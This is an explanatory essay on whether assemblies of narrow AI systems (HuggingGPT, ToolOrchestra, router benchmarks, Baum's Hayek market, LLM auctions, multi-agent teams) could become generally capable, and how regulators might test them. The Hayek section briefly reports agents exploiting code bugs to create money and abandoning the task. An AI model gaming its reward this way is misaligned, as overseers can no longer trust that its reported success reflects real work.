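All these scores depend on exactly what the tester tests, which is a problem even with one model. ARC-AGI-3, a descendant of a test that Chollet proposed in his 2019 paper, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the goal and the rules. People can solve all the games, and the score compares the number of actions an AI takes with a human baseline.

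In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for one model on two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and manages what it can remember. The Standard harness lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work.

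| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The best scores are 62.7% and 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort on the second harness than with maximum effort on the first. TNW also admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without mentioning that the scores came from different harnesses.

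OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect in July. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI turned on the same two kinds of memory. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize now publishes results for both harnesses.

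The Standard harness runs every company's model under the same conditions, so its figure for Astra is fairer for comparing models. The Provider Adapter figure gives a better idea of what Astra can do when its developer sets it up. Neither harness includes a specialist, and they differ only in memory, which alone accounted for about 37 points.

ARC Prize also tried a third harness that let Astra write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find its way, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together. A regulator who tested a component outside its assembly could therefore badly underestimate it. A useful score would have to come with details of the model, its version, its harness, its tools and how much computation it used. Even then, it would cover only the kind of task tested.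 ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals that the real world lacks.

### Tasks that no member can do alone

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) think general capability may first appear in a network of agents that each lack it, so they propose a test specifically for assemblies. The test looks for "collective capability signatures". A network has one if it routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, and does so across enough cognitive domains to meet a threshold for general intelligence.

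Their example of a combined task is producing a financial report. One agent searches for news and company filings, a second extracts the figures, and a third runs code to find trends. A fourth assigns the work and writes the summary. Completing one such task is weak evidence that an assembly is general, because even a calculator and a spelling checker can together do something neither can do alone. The requirement that an assembly work across many domains is meant to exclude such cases.

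The ten specialists easily meet the first half of the test. On jobs that need three domains, a specialist in one of them would succeed about 0.2% of the time by itself, compared with 39% for the assembly. Whether 39% is "routine" is a matter of choice. If a regulator set the bar at 50%, the assembly would fail today but pass once it had the router that is right 95% of the time, with no change to the specialists. Tomašev and colleagues anticipate sudden changes like this, and think a smarter way of distributing tasks could trigger one.

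The test can also miss a highly capable assembly. If one member is already general, the network may do nothing that this member couldn't do alone, and then there will be no signature. A regulator would need to test the members for generality as well.

The test is easiest to run on a market with an operator. Tomašev and colleagues want every agent in such a market to have a unique cryptographic identity tied to a verified legal owner, and every transaction to be recorded in a log that nobody can alter. On an open network, each firm may see only the requests that pass through its own systems. Reconstructing which systems had worked on a task would require an authority with power over all the firms to make them use common identifiers and hand over their records. If the firms were in several countries, several authorities would have to cooperate.

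The records would show what the network had done, but they could not rule out that one member could have done it alone. To rule that out, a tester would have to give each member the entire task. The owners would have to provide access, and the tester would have to decide what "alone" means. The ARC-AGI-3 results show how much this definition matters, since an agent without its usual memory may fail at something it could normally do. The tester would also have to repeat the tests whenever owners updated their systems.

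Nobody could test every possible group of agents, since a thousand agents form about 166 million groups of three alone. A tester could instead choose groups that have worked together, according to the records, or pose as a customer and submit new tasks to the network. New tasks give better evidence of generality because no developer could have prepared for them, but on a live network they have real consequences. For example, if the tester ordered an unusual chemical, somebody might make it. Testing a sealed copy of the network would avoid this, but all the owners would have to agree to supply copies of their systems.

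Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking three things over time: the hardest tasks that the best groups can solve, how often new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether agents form stable clusters that exchange a lot of information. The last is the easiest to measure, since it requires only records of which agents contacted each other and how much they sent. But such a cluster need not indicate generality, since the manufacturer's twelve services would form one whether they made a single line of goods or could take on any work a customer offered.

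## Language models that direct specialist models

A language model can act as the controller of a group of specialist models by accepting instructions and assigning the work. *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind, which connected ChatGPT to specialist models on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish AI models. At the time, ChatGPT could handle only text, while the specialists could recognise images, draw pictures or produce speech. HuggingGPT would be evidence that narrow systems can combine into a general one if its range of abilities came from the specialists. If that range came from ChatGPT, the system had a general component from the start.

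### One request in four stages

One user gave HuggingGPT a picture of an invoice number and typed "read the image example.jpg for me". In the first stage, task planning, ChatGPT received the request, a list of the 24 task types the system supported, a format for its answer and a few worked examples. It returned a plan with two tasks, converting the image to text and converting that text to speech. The speech task was listed as dependent on the first task, and the plan contained a placeholder for the text.

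Next, an ordinary program found models of the right type on Hugging Face, ranked them by downloads and gave ChatGPT descriptions of the most popular ones. ChatGPT then chose one for each task. This took some understanding of the request, because some image-to-text models write captions, which would have described the picture instead of reading its text. ChatGPT chose a Microsoft model that recognises printed text and a Facebook model that produces speech.

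In the execution stage, the software ran the Microsoft model, which returned "INVOICE NO: 18301/102/T0305". The software then replaced the placeholder with this text and ran the speech model. The software runs tasks at the same time when they don't depend on each other. Finally, ChatGPT received the request, the plan, the chosen models and their results, and wrote a reply that gave the invoice number and the location of the recording.

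Writing the reply can take judgement too. Another user asked what animal was in a picture and what it was doing. One specialist identified the animal as a tiger with 89% confidence, but another captioned the picture "a brown and white striped zebra laying on a rock". A third scored "sitting" at 83% and "laying down" at 74%. ChatGPT answered that it was a tiger lying down, which seems a sensible way to reconcile the three outputs. Its reply also gave a confidence of 77.8% that the tiger was lying down, but none of the specialists had produced that figure.

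### Better controllers make better plans

Shen and colleagues asked experts to write correct plans for 46 complex requests and checked how often each of four controllers produced the right plan. Some requests needed a simple sequence of tasks, while others needed a graph, in which tasks can branch and rejoin.

| Controller | Correct plans for sequences (%) | Correct plans for graphs (%) |
|---|---|---|
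| Alpaca-7b | 0 | 4.2 |
| Vicuna-7b | 7.5 | 10.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 18.2 | 20.8 |
| GPT-4 | 41.4 | 58.3 |

Alpaca and Vicuna are small open models with 7 billion parameters each, the numbers that training adjusts. The exact percentages mean little with so few requests. But GPT-3.5 also beat both small models easily in a larger test of about 3,500 requests for which GPT-4 had written the plans. Even on requests that needed only one task, GPT-3.5 named the right type of task 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Vicuna and 6% for Alpaca.

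Human judges then assessed complete answers to 130 requests. HuggingGPT satisfied 63% of the requests with GPT-3.5 as the controller, and 16% and 7% with slightly larger versions of Vicuna and Alpaca. The judges found GPT-3.5's plan reasonable for 78% of requests and its choice of models reasonable for 84%. If these two results were independent, both the plan and the choice of models would be reasonable for about 66% of requests, which is close to the 63% that succeeded. This suggests that HuggingGPT failed mostly because of the controller's decisions, and only occasionally because a well-chosen specialist performed badly.

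### Three ways to find where the generality lies

Three experiments can help to show which part of an assembly makes it general.

- Replace the controller with a fixed script, meaning a program that always follows the same steps or looks up the most similar stored case. If the assembly still handles requests that the programmer did not foresee, narrow parts and simple connecting software are enough. If it fails on them, the controller was supplying something that the programmer could not write down in advance.
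- Remove the specialists. If performance holds up, the controller was already general and capable without them. If it falls, the specialists were contributing skill, although not necessarily breadth.
- Swap in a weaker controller. If performance falls, the assembly depends on the controller's own ability. If it doesn't, then either directing the other components is easy or they are doing most of the thinking.

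An assembly may need both its controller and its specialists, so it can fail all three tests. It then helps to check which requests fail when a part is removed or weakened. Without a speech model, HuggingGPT could not read an invoice aloud, but it could still count the objects in a photograph. With a weaker controller, it got worse at every kind of request in Shen and colleagues' tests. By this standard, HuggingGPT's breadth came from its controller, ChatGPT, and each specialist added a skill.

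An app for blind users might always run text recognition and then speech, and a script like that could have handled the invoice but not the tiger. A programmer could write another script for questions about animals, but something would still have to decide from the user's words which script to run.

### How far a script can go

Shen and colleagues did not test a script, but other researchers have tested very simple methods on one part of the controller's job, choosing which model should answer a question. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared ten routing methods using 33 language models and 21 datasets. Most performed about equally well, and several, including commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) quotes the average scores:

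| Way of choosing a model | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.8 |
| The best single model every time | 68.0 |
| The best router | 71.9 |
| The best model for each dataset, chosen with hindsight | 73.1 |
| A model that answers correctly, whenever one exists | 91.6 |

The fourth method is a table with 21 entries, one for each dataset, and it beats every router. The comparison is unfair because the table relies on hindsight, but a nearest-neighbour router, which doesn't, also does well. It finds the past questions most similar to a new one and picks the model that did best on them, much as Drexler proposed matching tasks to services. *Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025) found that this method matched and often beat more complex routers. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) found it among the leading methods on all five of its benchmarks, and found that trained routers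 had no clear advantage even on hard questions.

A simple script can therefore choose a model about as well as a trained router can. But all the methods miss many questions that some model in the pool could have answered. This matters for a theoretical argument by Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, who claim that a router with specialists needs far less training data than a single model. They estimate the ratio of the two systems' errors as

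K × N^(1/D − 1/d),

where K is the number of specialists and N the number of training examples. D is the number of dimensions needed to describe all the inputs together, and d the number for the most complex single domain. With ten specialists, a billion examples, D = 50 and d = 5, the ratio is 10 × (10⁹)^(−0.18), or about 0.24, so the specialists make roughly a quarter as many errors.

The formula leaves out routing errors, which Liao and colleagues assume to be negligible. The twenty-point gap between the best router and a perfect choice suggests that these errors often aren't negligible. The formula also assumes that the single model doesn't use the division into domains, although a large network might learn the division by itself.

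The routing experiments only partly test scripts. Every model in the *LLMRouterBench* pool is a language model that can attempt a wide range of questions, which helps explain why random choice scored almost 49%. By contrast, sending the invoice to a speech model would have produced nothing useful. A router that picks one model for a whole question also never has to divide the question into parts.

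### A small controller with large models to call

More recent controllers are trained specifically for the job. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a project by NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong, trained a controller called Orchestrator-8B from Qwen3-8B, a small general-purpose language model with 8 billion parameters. For each task, it can take up to fifty turns, alternating between reasoning and calling a tool. The tools include web search, a program that runs code, specialist models for mathematics and coding, and much stronger general models such as GPT-5.

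Su and colleagues trained Orchestrator with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. Orchestrator received a reward only if it solved the task, and a larger one if it did so cheaply, quickly and with the tools the user preferred. The researchers varied the available tools and their prices between tasks so that Orchestrator could not memorise one toolkit.

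They tested it on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of PhD-level questions, and FRAMES, whose questions require facts from 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles. They also used τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for airlines, shops and telecom companies. All the controllers in the table could call the same tools and models. The cost is the average for a task from HLE or FRAMES.

| Controller | HLE (%) | FRAMES (%) | τ²-Bench (%) | Cost (US cents) |
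|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19.7 | 52.4 | 55.8 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5 | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 |
| Llama-Nemotron-49B | 25.8 | 57.9 | 66.7 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.8 | 74.2 | 75.6 | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 34.6 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 52.5 |
| Orchestrator-8B | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 |

Orchestrator had the best score on every test and the lowest cost. It took 8.2 minutes per task, compared with 13.6 for GPT-5. Without other models and with only basic tools such as search and code, GPT-5 scored 35.1%, 74.0% and 77.7% at 30.2 cents a task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 scored 84.2% on τ²-Bench, higher than Orchestrator, but Su and colleagues could not reproduce that figure.

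In HuggingGPT, stronger models made better controllers, but here GPT-5 was the second-worst controller. It did much better on HLE with basic tools alone than when it could also delegate. In a pilot study, 98% of its calls went to itself or to GPT-5-mini, a cheaper and weaker version. The far weaker Qwen3-8B, untrained, did better by calling GPT-5 about six times per task. So a weak controller can do well if it chooses the right models to call and a strong general model is among them.

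Su and colleagues' results also include a version of the removal test, although for the untrained Qwen3-8B rather than for Orchestrator. On HLE, Qwen3-8B scored 30.6% with all the tools, 4.7% without the other language models, and 3.2% with no tools. It was clearly not answering most of the questions itself. But the removed models included GPT-5, so the drop is weak evidence of what narrow specialists contribute.

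Most of the system's ability seems to come from the general models that Orchestrator calls. On average, it made 4.9 calls per task to other language models, of which only about 0.3 went to the dedicated mathematics and coding models and the rest to general ones. When Su and colleagues gave it an unfamiliar pool without GPT-5, its score fell to 22.0% on HLE and 48.8% on τ²-Bench. Both scores are within three points of what Claude Opus 4.1, a member of the new pool, achieved with basic tools. On FRAMES, however, Orchestrator kept a ten-point lead over Opus, so it was adding something there.

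### General, or only good at delegation

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, has built two controllers that are also small but have very different jobs. *TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes one, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters and a small added network of about 10,000. On each turn, it picks one of seven language models and gives it one of three roles. A thinker plans, a worker carries out a step and a verifier checks the answer. The system stops when a verifier accepts the answer or after five turns. It discards any text the controller generates, so the controller can't write instructions and only chooses from 21 combinations of model and role.

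This controller does more than a script does. It scored 61% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, while an older method that combines several models' answers through a fixed pipeline scored 39%. But whichever large model has the thinker role does the planning, and the controller performs one narrow task on all kinds of questions.

In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a controller with 7 billion parameters that does the planning itself. It writes up to five subtasks in plain English, assigns each to a model and decides which earlier results that model may see. For example, it asked one model to devise an efficient algorithm for a programming problem and another to implement it in Python. They trained the controller on only 960 problems, rewarding it according to the final answer. During training it started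 to ask for plans and checks without being taught to. It averaged 77.3% over seven tests, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5, the best of the models it directed. Similar work has continued in 2026 with Sakana's Fugu, which, according to *GVS5H* (2026), learns to assemble a team of expert models for each query.

Xu and colleagues' controller seems to be good only at delegation, but Nielsen and colleagues' controller and Orchestrator are probably best described as general but inexpert, like a new manager who can follow a discussion in any department without being able to do the work. Both began as general-purpose language models. Nielsen and colleagues' controller divided unfamiliar problems into sensible parts on three tests that were not part of its training, which requires some understanding of what the problems are about. Orchestrator adapted to models for which it had only written descriptions.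 It still depended on other models' expertise, since its scores fell sharply when it lost access to GPT-5.

Under Aguirre's definitions, Orchestrator has at most two of autonomy, generality and intelligence, whether a regulator classes it as general or narrow, as long as the regulator tests it without the models it calls. It presumably counts as autonomous because it works through long tasks unsupervised. If the regulator classes it as general, it is not expert enough across its range to count as intelligent. If the regulator classes it as a narrow system for delegation, it may well be expert at that task, but it lacks generality.

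### Experts inside one network

Many large language models contain components called "experts", which are easy to confuse with specialist models. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many small sub-networks and a gate that sends each word, or piece of a word, to a few of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) covers the method in its chapter on language model architecture. The method only superficially resembles HuggingGPT, because a single training run normally adjusts the gate and the experts together, and the experts output lists of numbers that mean nothing outside the network. An expert may respond to punctuation or a spelling pattern instead of a subject such as law, and it can't perform a task by itself.

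HuggingGPT, by contrast, can use a new specialist as soon as someone supplies a description of it, provided the specialist performs a supported type of task. Each specialist also works without the others. A rule based on these two properties should therefore treat a mixture-of-experts model as one system. The developer of a model with 64 experts could not reasonably claim to have built 64 narrow systems, since none of the experts does a complete task.

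### Which controllers a rule would catch

HuggingGPT is weak evidence that narrow systems can become general by combining, because its controller was a general model. It also poses less of a problem for a two-property rule than it first appears to. If the manufacturer uses a frontier model to run its twelve services unsupervised, a regulator who scores systems one at a time would probably catch that model, just as they would probably catch the service that can train any other.

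A weak controller with superhuman specialists is harder to detect. Suppose the manufacturer trains a small model like Orchestrator to direct its twelve services. All thirteen systems are autonomous, but the controller isn't expert and the services aren't general, so each scores two for having two of the three properties. Together they can understand almost any request and perform some better than any person, but only those that the twelve services cover. With thousands of services, the assembly could come close to having all three properties even though no single system in it did.

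None of these experiments tests that combination. Shen and colleagues used narrow specialists, but these were not superhuman, and the small controllers had no special training. The newer controllers have the training but rely on general models such as GPT-5. Whether a weak controller would be good enough probably depends on how much of the job a single specialist can do. Somebody who barely knows the rules of chess can beat a grandmaster by copying a computer's moves. If one specialist could design a dangerous virus from a short description, its controller would hardly need to understand biology. Running the manufacturer is more demanding. In a conflict like the one over the undeliverable alloy, the controller can't copy the answer from either service, because each has information about only half of the problem.

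## Networks and markets with no central controller

An assembly of narrow AI systems may not need a controller. Nobody assigns the work in a market, yet loggers, graphite miners, chemists and shippers together produce pencils that none of them could make alone. If narrow AI systems could organise themselves in the same way, they might have general capability as a group even though no single system was general, and a regulator would have no controller to evaluate.

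### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind think that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that is generally capable even though no single agent in it is. One reason they give is that a frontier model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper agents with particular skills or tools. An agent that can't do a task well passes all or part of it to one that can. The network could become general gradually as agents join, or suddenly if someone finds a much better way to distribute the work. The network could also hire people for narrow tasks.

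Agents need a common format for passing work to each other. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 as an open standard for connecting AI systems to data and tools. Google followed in 2025 with Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets an agent publish a description of what it can do and accept tasks from other agents. Connecting 100 agents directly to each other without a standard could take 4,950 separate links, one for each pair, whereas a standard lets each agent use only one connection.

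This lowers transaction costs, which are the costs of finding a supplier, agreeing on terms and checking the result. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because these costs often make it cheaper to employ someone than to use the market for every job. If the costs fall far enough, a loose network of agents could do work that now requires a company.

But a protocol does little to make work easier to check. A service that designs brackets can't judge the legal advice it buys. Tomašev and colleagues suggest smart contracts, programs that release payment once a task meets set conditions, but concede that complex tasks would probably need an "AI judge" as well. A judge able to assess legal advice, chemistry and accounts would itself be fairly general, even if it didn't direct the other systems.

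Their own example, the financial report, also has a controller, since one of the four agents assigns the work. They don't require the agents to be narrow, only to fall short of AGI, and developers build most current agents on general language models. In *From AGI to ASI*, another Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call specialisation in today's groups of agents "often superficial", because it comes from giving a general model different instructions or from general agents dividing the work among themselves. They think such groups often gain from working in parallel rather than from specialising. Today's networks are therefore weak evidence about what narrow systems can do in combination.

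The hardest version of the claim is that a network could become general even if none of its parts is general. For that to happen, work would have to reach the right part without anyone directing it, the parts would have to exchange enough information to fit their results together, and the network would have to handle tasks that no part was built for.

### Rules that bid for control

In the late 1990s, the computer scientist Eric Baum built a system in which very simple programs competed to act, and named it Hayek after the economist Friedrich Hayek. Its forerunners were John Holland's classifier systems, in which rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that" bid for the right to act. Holland's rules rarely formed stable chains more than a few steps long. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, blame the way the rules shared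 rewards. Many rules were active at once, so a rule could profit by being active when a reward arrived, even if it had made things worse.

Hayek avoids this by selling the whole problem to one agent at a time. Each agent is a short program with some money. In every auction, it simulates its own moves, estimates the value of the resulting position, and bids that amount or all its money, whichever is less. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner and makes its moves. It then collects any reward, plus the next winner's bid. Rich agents create mutated copies of themselves, and the system deletes agents whose wealth falls below their starting capital.

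Baum and Durdanovic give the bids for one game of Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player frees a car from a traffic jam. The table shows each agent's gain, calculated from these bids, ignoring a small tax and the share of profits that agents pay to their creators.

| Auction | Winner | Paid | Received | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent A | 6.75 | 7.37 | 0.62 |
| 2 | Agent B | 7.37 | 9.21 | 1.84 |
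| 3 | Agent C | 9.21 | 13.74 | 4.53 |
| 4 | Agent D | 13.74 | 13.85 | 0.11 |
| 5 | Agent D | 13.85 | 13.00 | −0.85 |

None of the agents needed a plan for the whole game. The only reward was the 13 at the end, but A, B and C each made money by selling the position to the next agent for more than they had paid. Agent D bid slightly too much and lost money on this puzzle, although it profited on others.

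The main test of Baum and Durdanovic's system was Blocks World, in which it had to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving blocks one at a time among three other stacks. It received a reward only if it completed the copy and then declared that it had finished. With a built-in function that counted the correctly placed blocks, the system solved virtually all 100-block problems, and its best run solved almost 90% of 200-block problems. A neural network with the same function solved problems of up to about eight blocks, on an easier version of the task.

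Hundreds of agents acted in turn on the largest problems. They had evolved into three types without anyone programming the roles: cleaners removed wrong blocks, stackers added right ones and closers declared the job done. When the researchers let lower bidders win the auction some of the time, the system never solved a problem with more than six blocks. When bugs in the code let agents create money, they did so and stopped cooperating on the problems.

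This is good evidence that work can reach the right part of a system without a controller. It helped that every agent could simulate its moves before bidding. But the manufacturer's purchasing service can't place an order and see how the year turns out before deciding what the chance to order is worth.

### Skills that the market could not find

Hayek was much worse at finding difficult skills than at combining easy ones. Without the function that counted correct blocks, it evolved an approximation and solved problems of about 50 blocks. After the researchers added an instruction that chose at random between two pieces of code, it discovered the exact function, but its version ran so slowly that after a week the system could reliably solve only 20-block problems.

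On the Rubik's cube, Hayek made progress for a few days and then stopped improving, whatever reward scheme the researchers used. The more of the cube is correct, the more moves it takes to improve it without undoing earlier work, and random mutation rarely produces a long sequence that works. The best run could solve nine of the 40 Rush Hour puzzles, and all the runs together solved 15.

Baum and Durdanovic also tried agents that created other agents. This is a small-scale version of Drexler's service that makes services, built from simple parts instead of a language model. The system did 30% to 50% better than a control that replaced the creators' products with random mutations. But the creators used so much computing time that the system did no better overall than the simpler one without them.

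A successor, Hayek4, reportedly found five rules that could solve Blocks World problems of any size. *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* reports that Hayek4 was "rather difficult to reproduce". On larger problems, the paper's own version became unstable or found no solution within several days. When the five rules were put in by hand, however, it reliably built taller and taller stacks, reaching 30 blocks within 1,000 attempts. This version differed from the original in a few ways, but the results suggest that a market can run a good set of rules much more easily than it can discover one.

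The agents also worked only on the puzzle they had evolved to solve, and each puzzle had its own population of agents and its own vocabulary, such as an instruction for finding the car that blocks another car. Baum and Durdanovic left it to later work to find out whether skills from one puzzle could help with another. Their results show that simple parts can become very good at one kind of problem, which is still far from general capability.

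### What a price can carry

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) summarises the economist Hayek's argument that useful knowledge is scattered among many people and no central authority can collect it all. Prices let people act on each other's knowledge without sharing it. If an alloy becomes scarce, its price rises, and buyers use less of it without knowing whether a mine has flooded or a rival has placed a large order.

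According to Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, the price in the Hayek program serves as an estimate of the future reward from using an agent. The agent with the highest estimate acts next, and the price keeps out new agents unless they can be expected to do better than their direct competitors. This takes surprisingly little intelligence from the participants. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder ran markets in which programs made random offers, subject only to a rule against trading at a loss, and the markets still captured nearly all the possible gains from trade.

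But those programs were trading a known good, and a price is only one number. In the manufacturer's conflict over the undeliverable alloy, a high price for early delivery could make the design service switch to another alloy on its list. The price could not convey that a softer alloy was in stock and would work if the bracket were two millimetres thicker. The supplier would have to send that in a message the design service could interpret. MCP and A2A can carry the message, but they can't make a narrow system interpret something outside its training.

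Hayek's agents did not need to send each other messages because they could all inspect the same blocks. Baum and Durdanovic thought that very complex problems might need an economy in which agents bought and sold information, but wrote that they had not worked out how to build one.

Prices also leave out harm to anyone outside the deal, unless someone adds it. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of an agent that fills a shared database with repetitive text, making searches slower and less accurate for everyone else. They would charge the agent a fee that rises with the amount of repetition. Setting that fee requires someone to notice the harm and estimate its cost, which again takes judgement from outside the market.

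### Why human markets are weak evidence

Human markets, like Drexler's human organisations, are weak evidence that narrow AI systems can combine into general capability, because each specialist is a person who could learn another trade. A high price shows that customers want more of a product, but not how to make it. Human markets adapt to new products because the people in them can learn how to make them.

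Firms depend on the same ability. Workers in a dispute sometimes "work to rule", doing only what their contracts and the rule book require. This can slow an organisation badly, because the rules never cover everything and employees normally use their judgement to fill the gaps. A firm of narrow systems would always work to rule. Its developers could write much better rules than most employers do, but they would have to foresee the gaps or include a component that could deal with them.

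### The same auction with language models

Qi and colleagues rebuilt Baum's auction with language models. All agents run on the same frozen model and differ only in their instructions, money and fixed bids. Each agent has one instruction for when to offer to act and another for what to do. A new agent enters with a bid just above its competitors' bids, so it gets at least one chance to act. Agents pay rent, and the system replaces those that go bankrupt.

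The researchers limited each agent to part of the job. On a set of mathematics problems, agents that planned, calculated or checked in short passages scored 15.9% before training. After training, they averaged 43.9% across runs and scored 57.0% in the best run. The same model scored 51.9% when it worked on whole problems alone, so a typical market did worse than the single model. On financial questions, agents with one tool each improved from 45% to 60%, while a single agent with all four tools scored 45%.

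The auction seems to have contributed to these gains. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* reports that performance generally fell when the researchers removed parts of the market. But a language model limited to one tool is not a narrow system, because it can still read an unfamiliar question and judge whether its tool would help, whereas Baum's agents had to evolve that judgement separately for each puzzle. Qi and colleagues' results suggest that an auction can replace a controller, but not that it can replace the underlying general model.

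Such a market is still a problem for a rule that allows each system only two of the three properties of autonomy, generality and expertise. Each agent could comply by being autonomous and general but not expert. If the market made the agents expert together, the combined system would have all three properties, and there would be no controller for the regulator to hold responsible.

Genewein and colleagues expect more from groups of AI systems, but they consider groups whose members already match a typical person across most mental work. They ask whether millions of such agents could outperform large organisations of human experts, and think markets or central direction might make this possible. Human organisations need layers of management partly because people communicate slowly. An AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, so central control might work better for AI than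 for people. Even for these general agents, Genewein and colleagues call the emergence of abilities from interaction "poorly understood" and leave open which kinds of tasks groups could handle.

A network of narrow systems might also gain general capability by hiring people. If the manufacturer's services couldn't settle the conflict over the alloy, they could pay a freelance engineer to choose a substitute, and they could hire someone whenever they met a problem that none of them was built for. A regulator who tested only the software would find twelve narrow systems and miss the capability that hired people add. The engineer would hardly count as human oversight, since she would see only one question about a bracket and nothing about the company that asked it.

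## Do teams of AI systems outperform their best member?

A team of AI systems can do worse than one of its members working alone. In the auction experiments by Qi and colleagues, a typical market of language models solved fewer mathematics problems than the same model did by itself. Teams outperform single systems in some comparisons, but they usually use more computation, and a single system might have improved as much with the same amount. To isolate the effect of teamwork, researchers have to give the team and the single system the same models, tools and amount of computation.

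### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. They used nine language models on four of the sets and eight on the other two, which made 260 configurations. In most of the teams, every agent ran on the same model. The teams worked in different ways:

- Independent agents worked separately, and a program joined their answers without comparing them.
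- In a centralised team, a controller assigned the work and checked the results.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debated with each other to reach a consensus.
- A hybrid team had a controller but also let the agents exchange messages directly.

| Tasks | Single agent's score (%) | Change with the best kind of team (%) | Change with the worst kind of team (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | +81 | +57 |
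| Web research | 31.8 | +9 | −35 |
| Office work | 62.9 | +6 | −11 |
| Command-line work | 34.4 | +2 | −19 |
| Fixing software | 52.2 | −2 | −15 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | −39 | −70 |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score. On financial analysis, for example, centralised teams scored 63.1%, which is 81% higher than the single agent's 34.9%. The table somewhat overstates the teams' advantage, because it shows the best of four kinds of team, chosen after the results were known. Centralised teams averaged 44.0% over the six sets, compared with 45.5% for the single agent. Across all four kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%.

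The financial questions were easy to divide among agents. One agent read the news, another searched company filings and a third assessed the effects on operations, while the controller combined their findings. A single agent had to search one source after another and covered less. Both setups used the same model, so a regulator who tested only a single agent would miss the gain. In Minecraft, a single agent asked to make a wall from diorite, a kind of stone, looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the team's messages used up budget it needed for thinking.

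Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to their results and derived a rule of thumb that teams tend to help when a single agent scores below about 45% and hurt when it scores higher. The rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set. But each combination had only 20 tasks, which gives a margin of error of about 20 points, and the effect behind the rule was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for similarities between results from the same task set. The effect of the single agent's score is also hard to separate from that of the type of task. Single agents scored about the same on command-line work as on financial analysis, yet teams gained almost nothing on command-line work.

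### How teams fail

Cemri and colleagues (2025) identified 14 ways in which teams of language models fail. Kim and colleagues follow their scheme in sorting errors into poor specifications, misalignment between agents and failures of verification. All three could occur at the manufacturer. Its controller might request a cheaper bracket without specifying how much weight the bracket must hold. The purchasing service might treat a quantity as pounds when the design service had given it in kilograms. Or the inspection service might approve a weak bracket because it checks only the dimensions.

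A controller that checks the work can prevent some errors. Kim and colleagues found that the rate of failing to use information already established was between 15.8% and 25.2% for single agents, compared with 8.3% for centralised teams. But teams also make errors that a single agent can't, such as misreading each other's messages. The rate of these coordination errors was 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated communication rules.

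Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, decentralised teams by 7.8, hybrid teams by 5.1 and centralised teams by 4.4. Based on records of what the agents wrote, these figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more tasks the teams failed. The teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent.

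Larger teams also spend more of their effort on communication. Kim and colleagues estimate the number of turns that a team of n agents takes as

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

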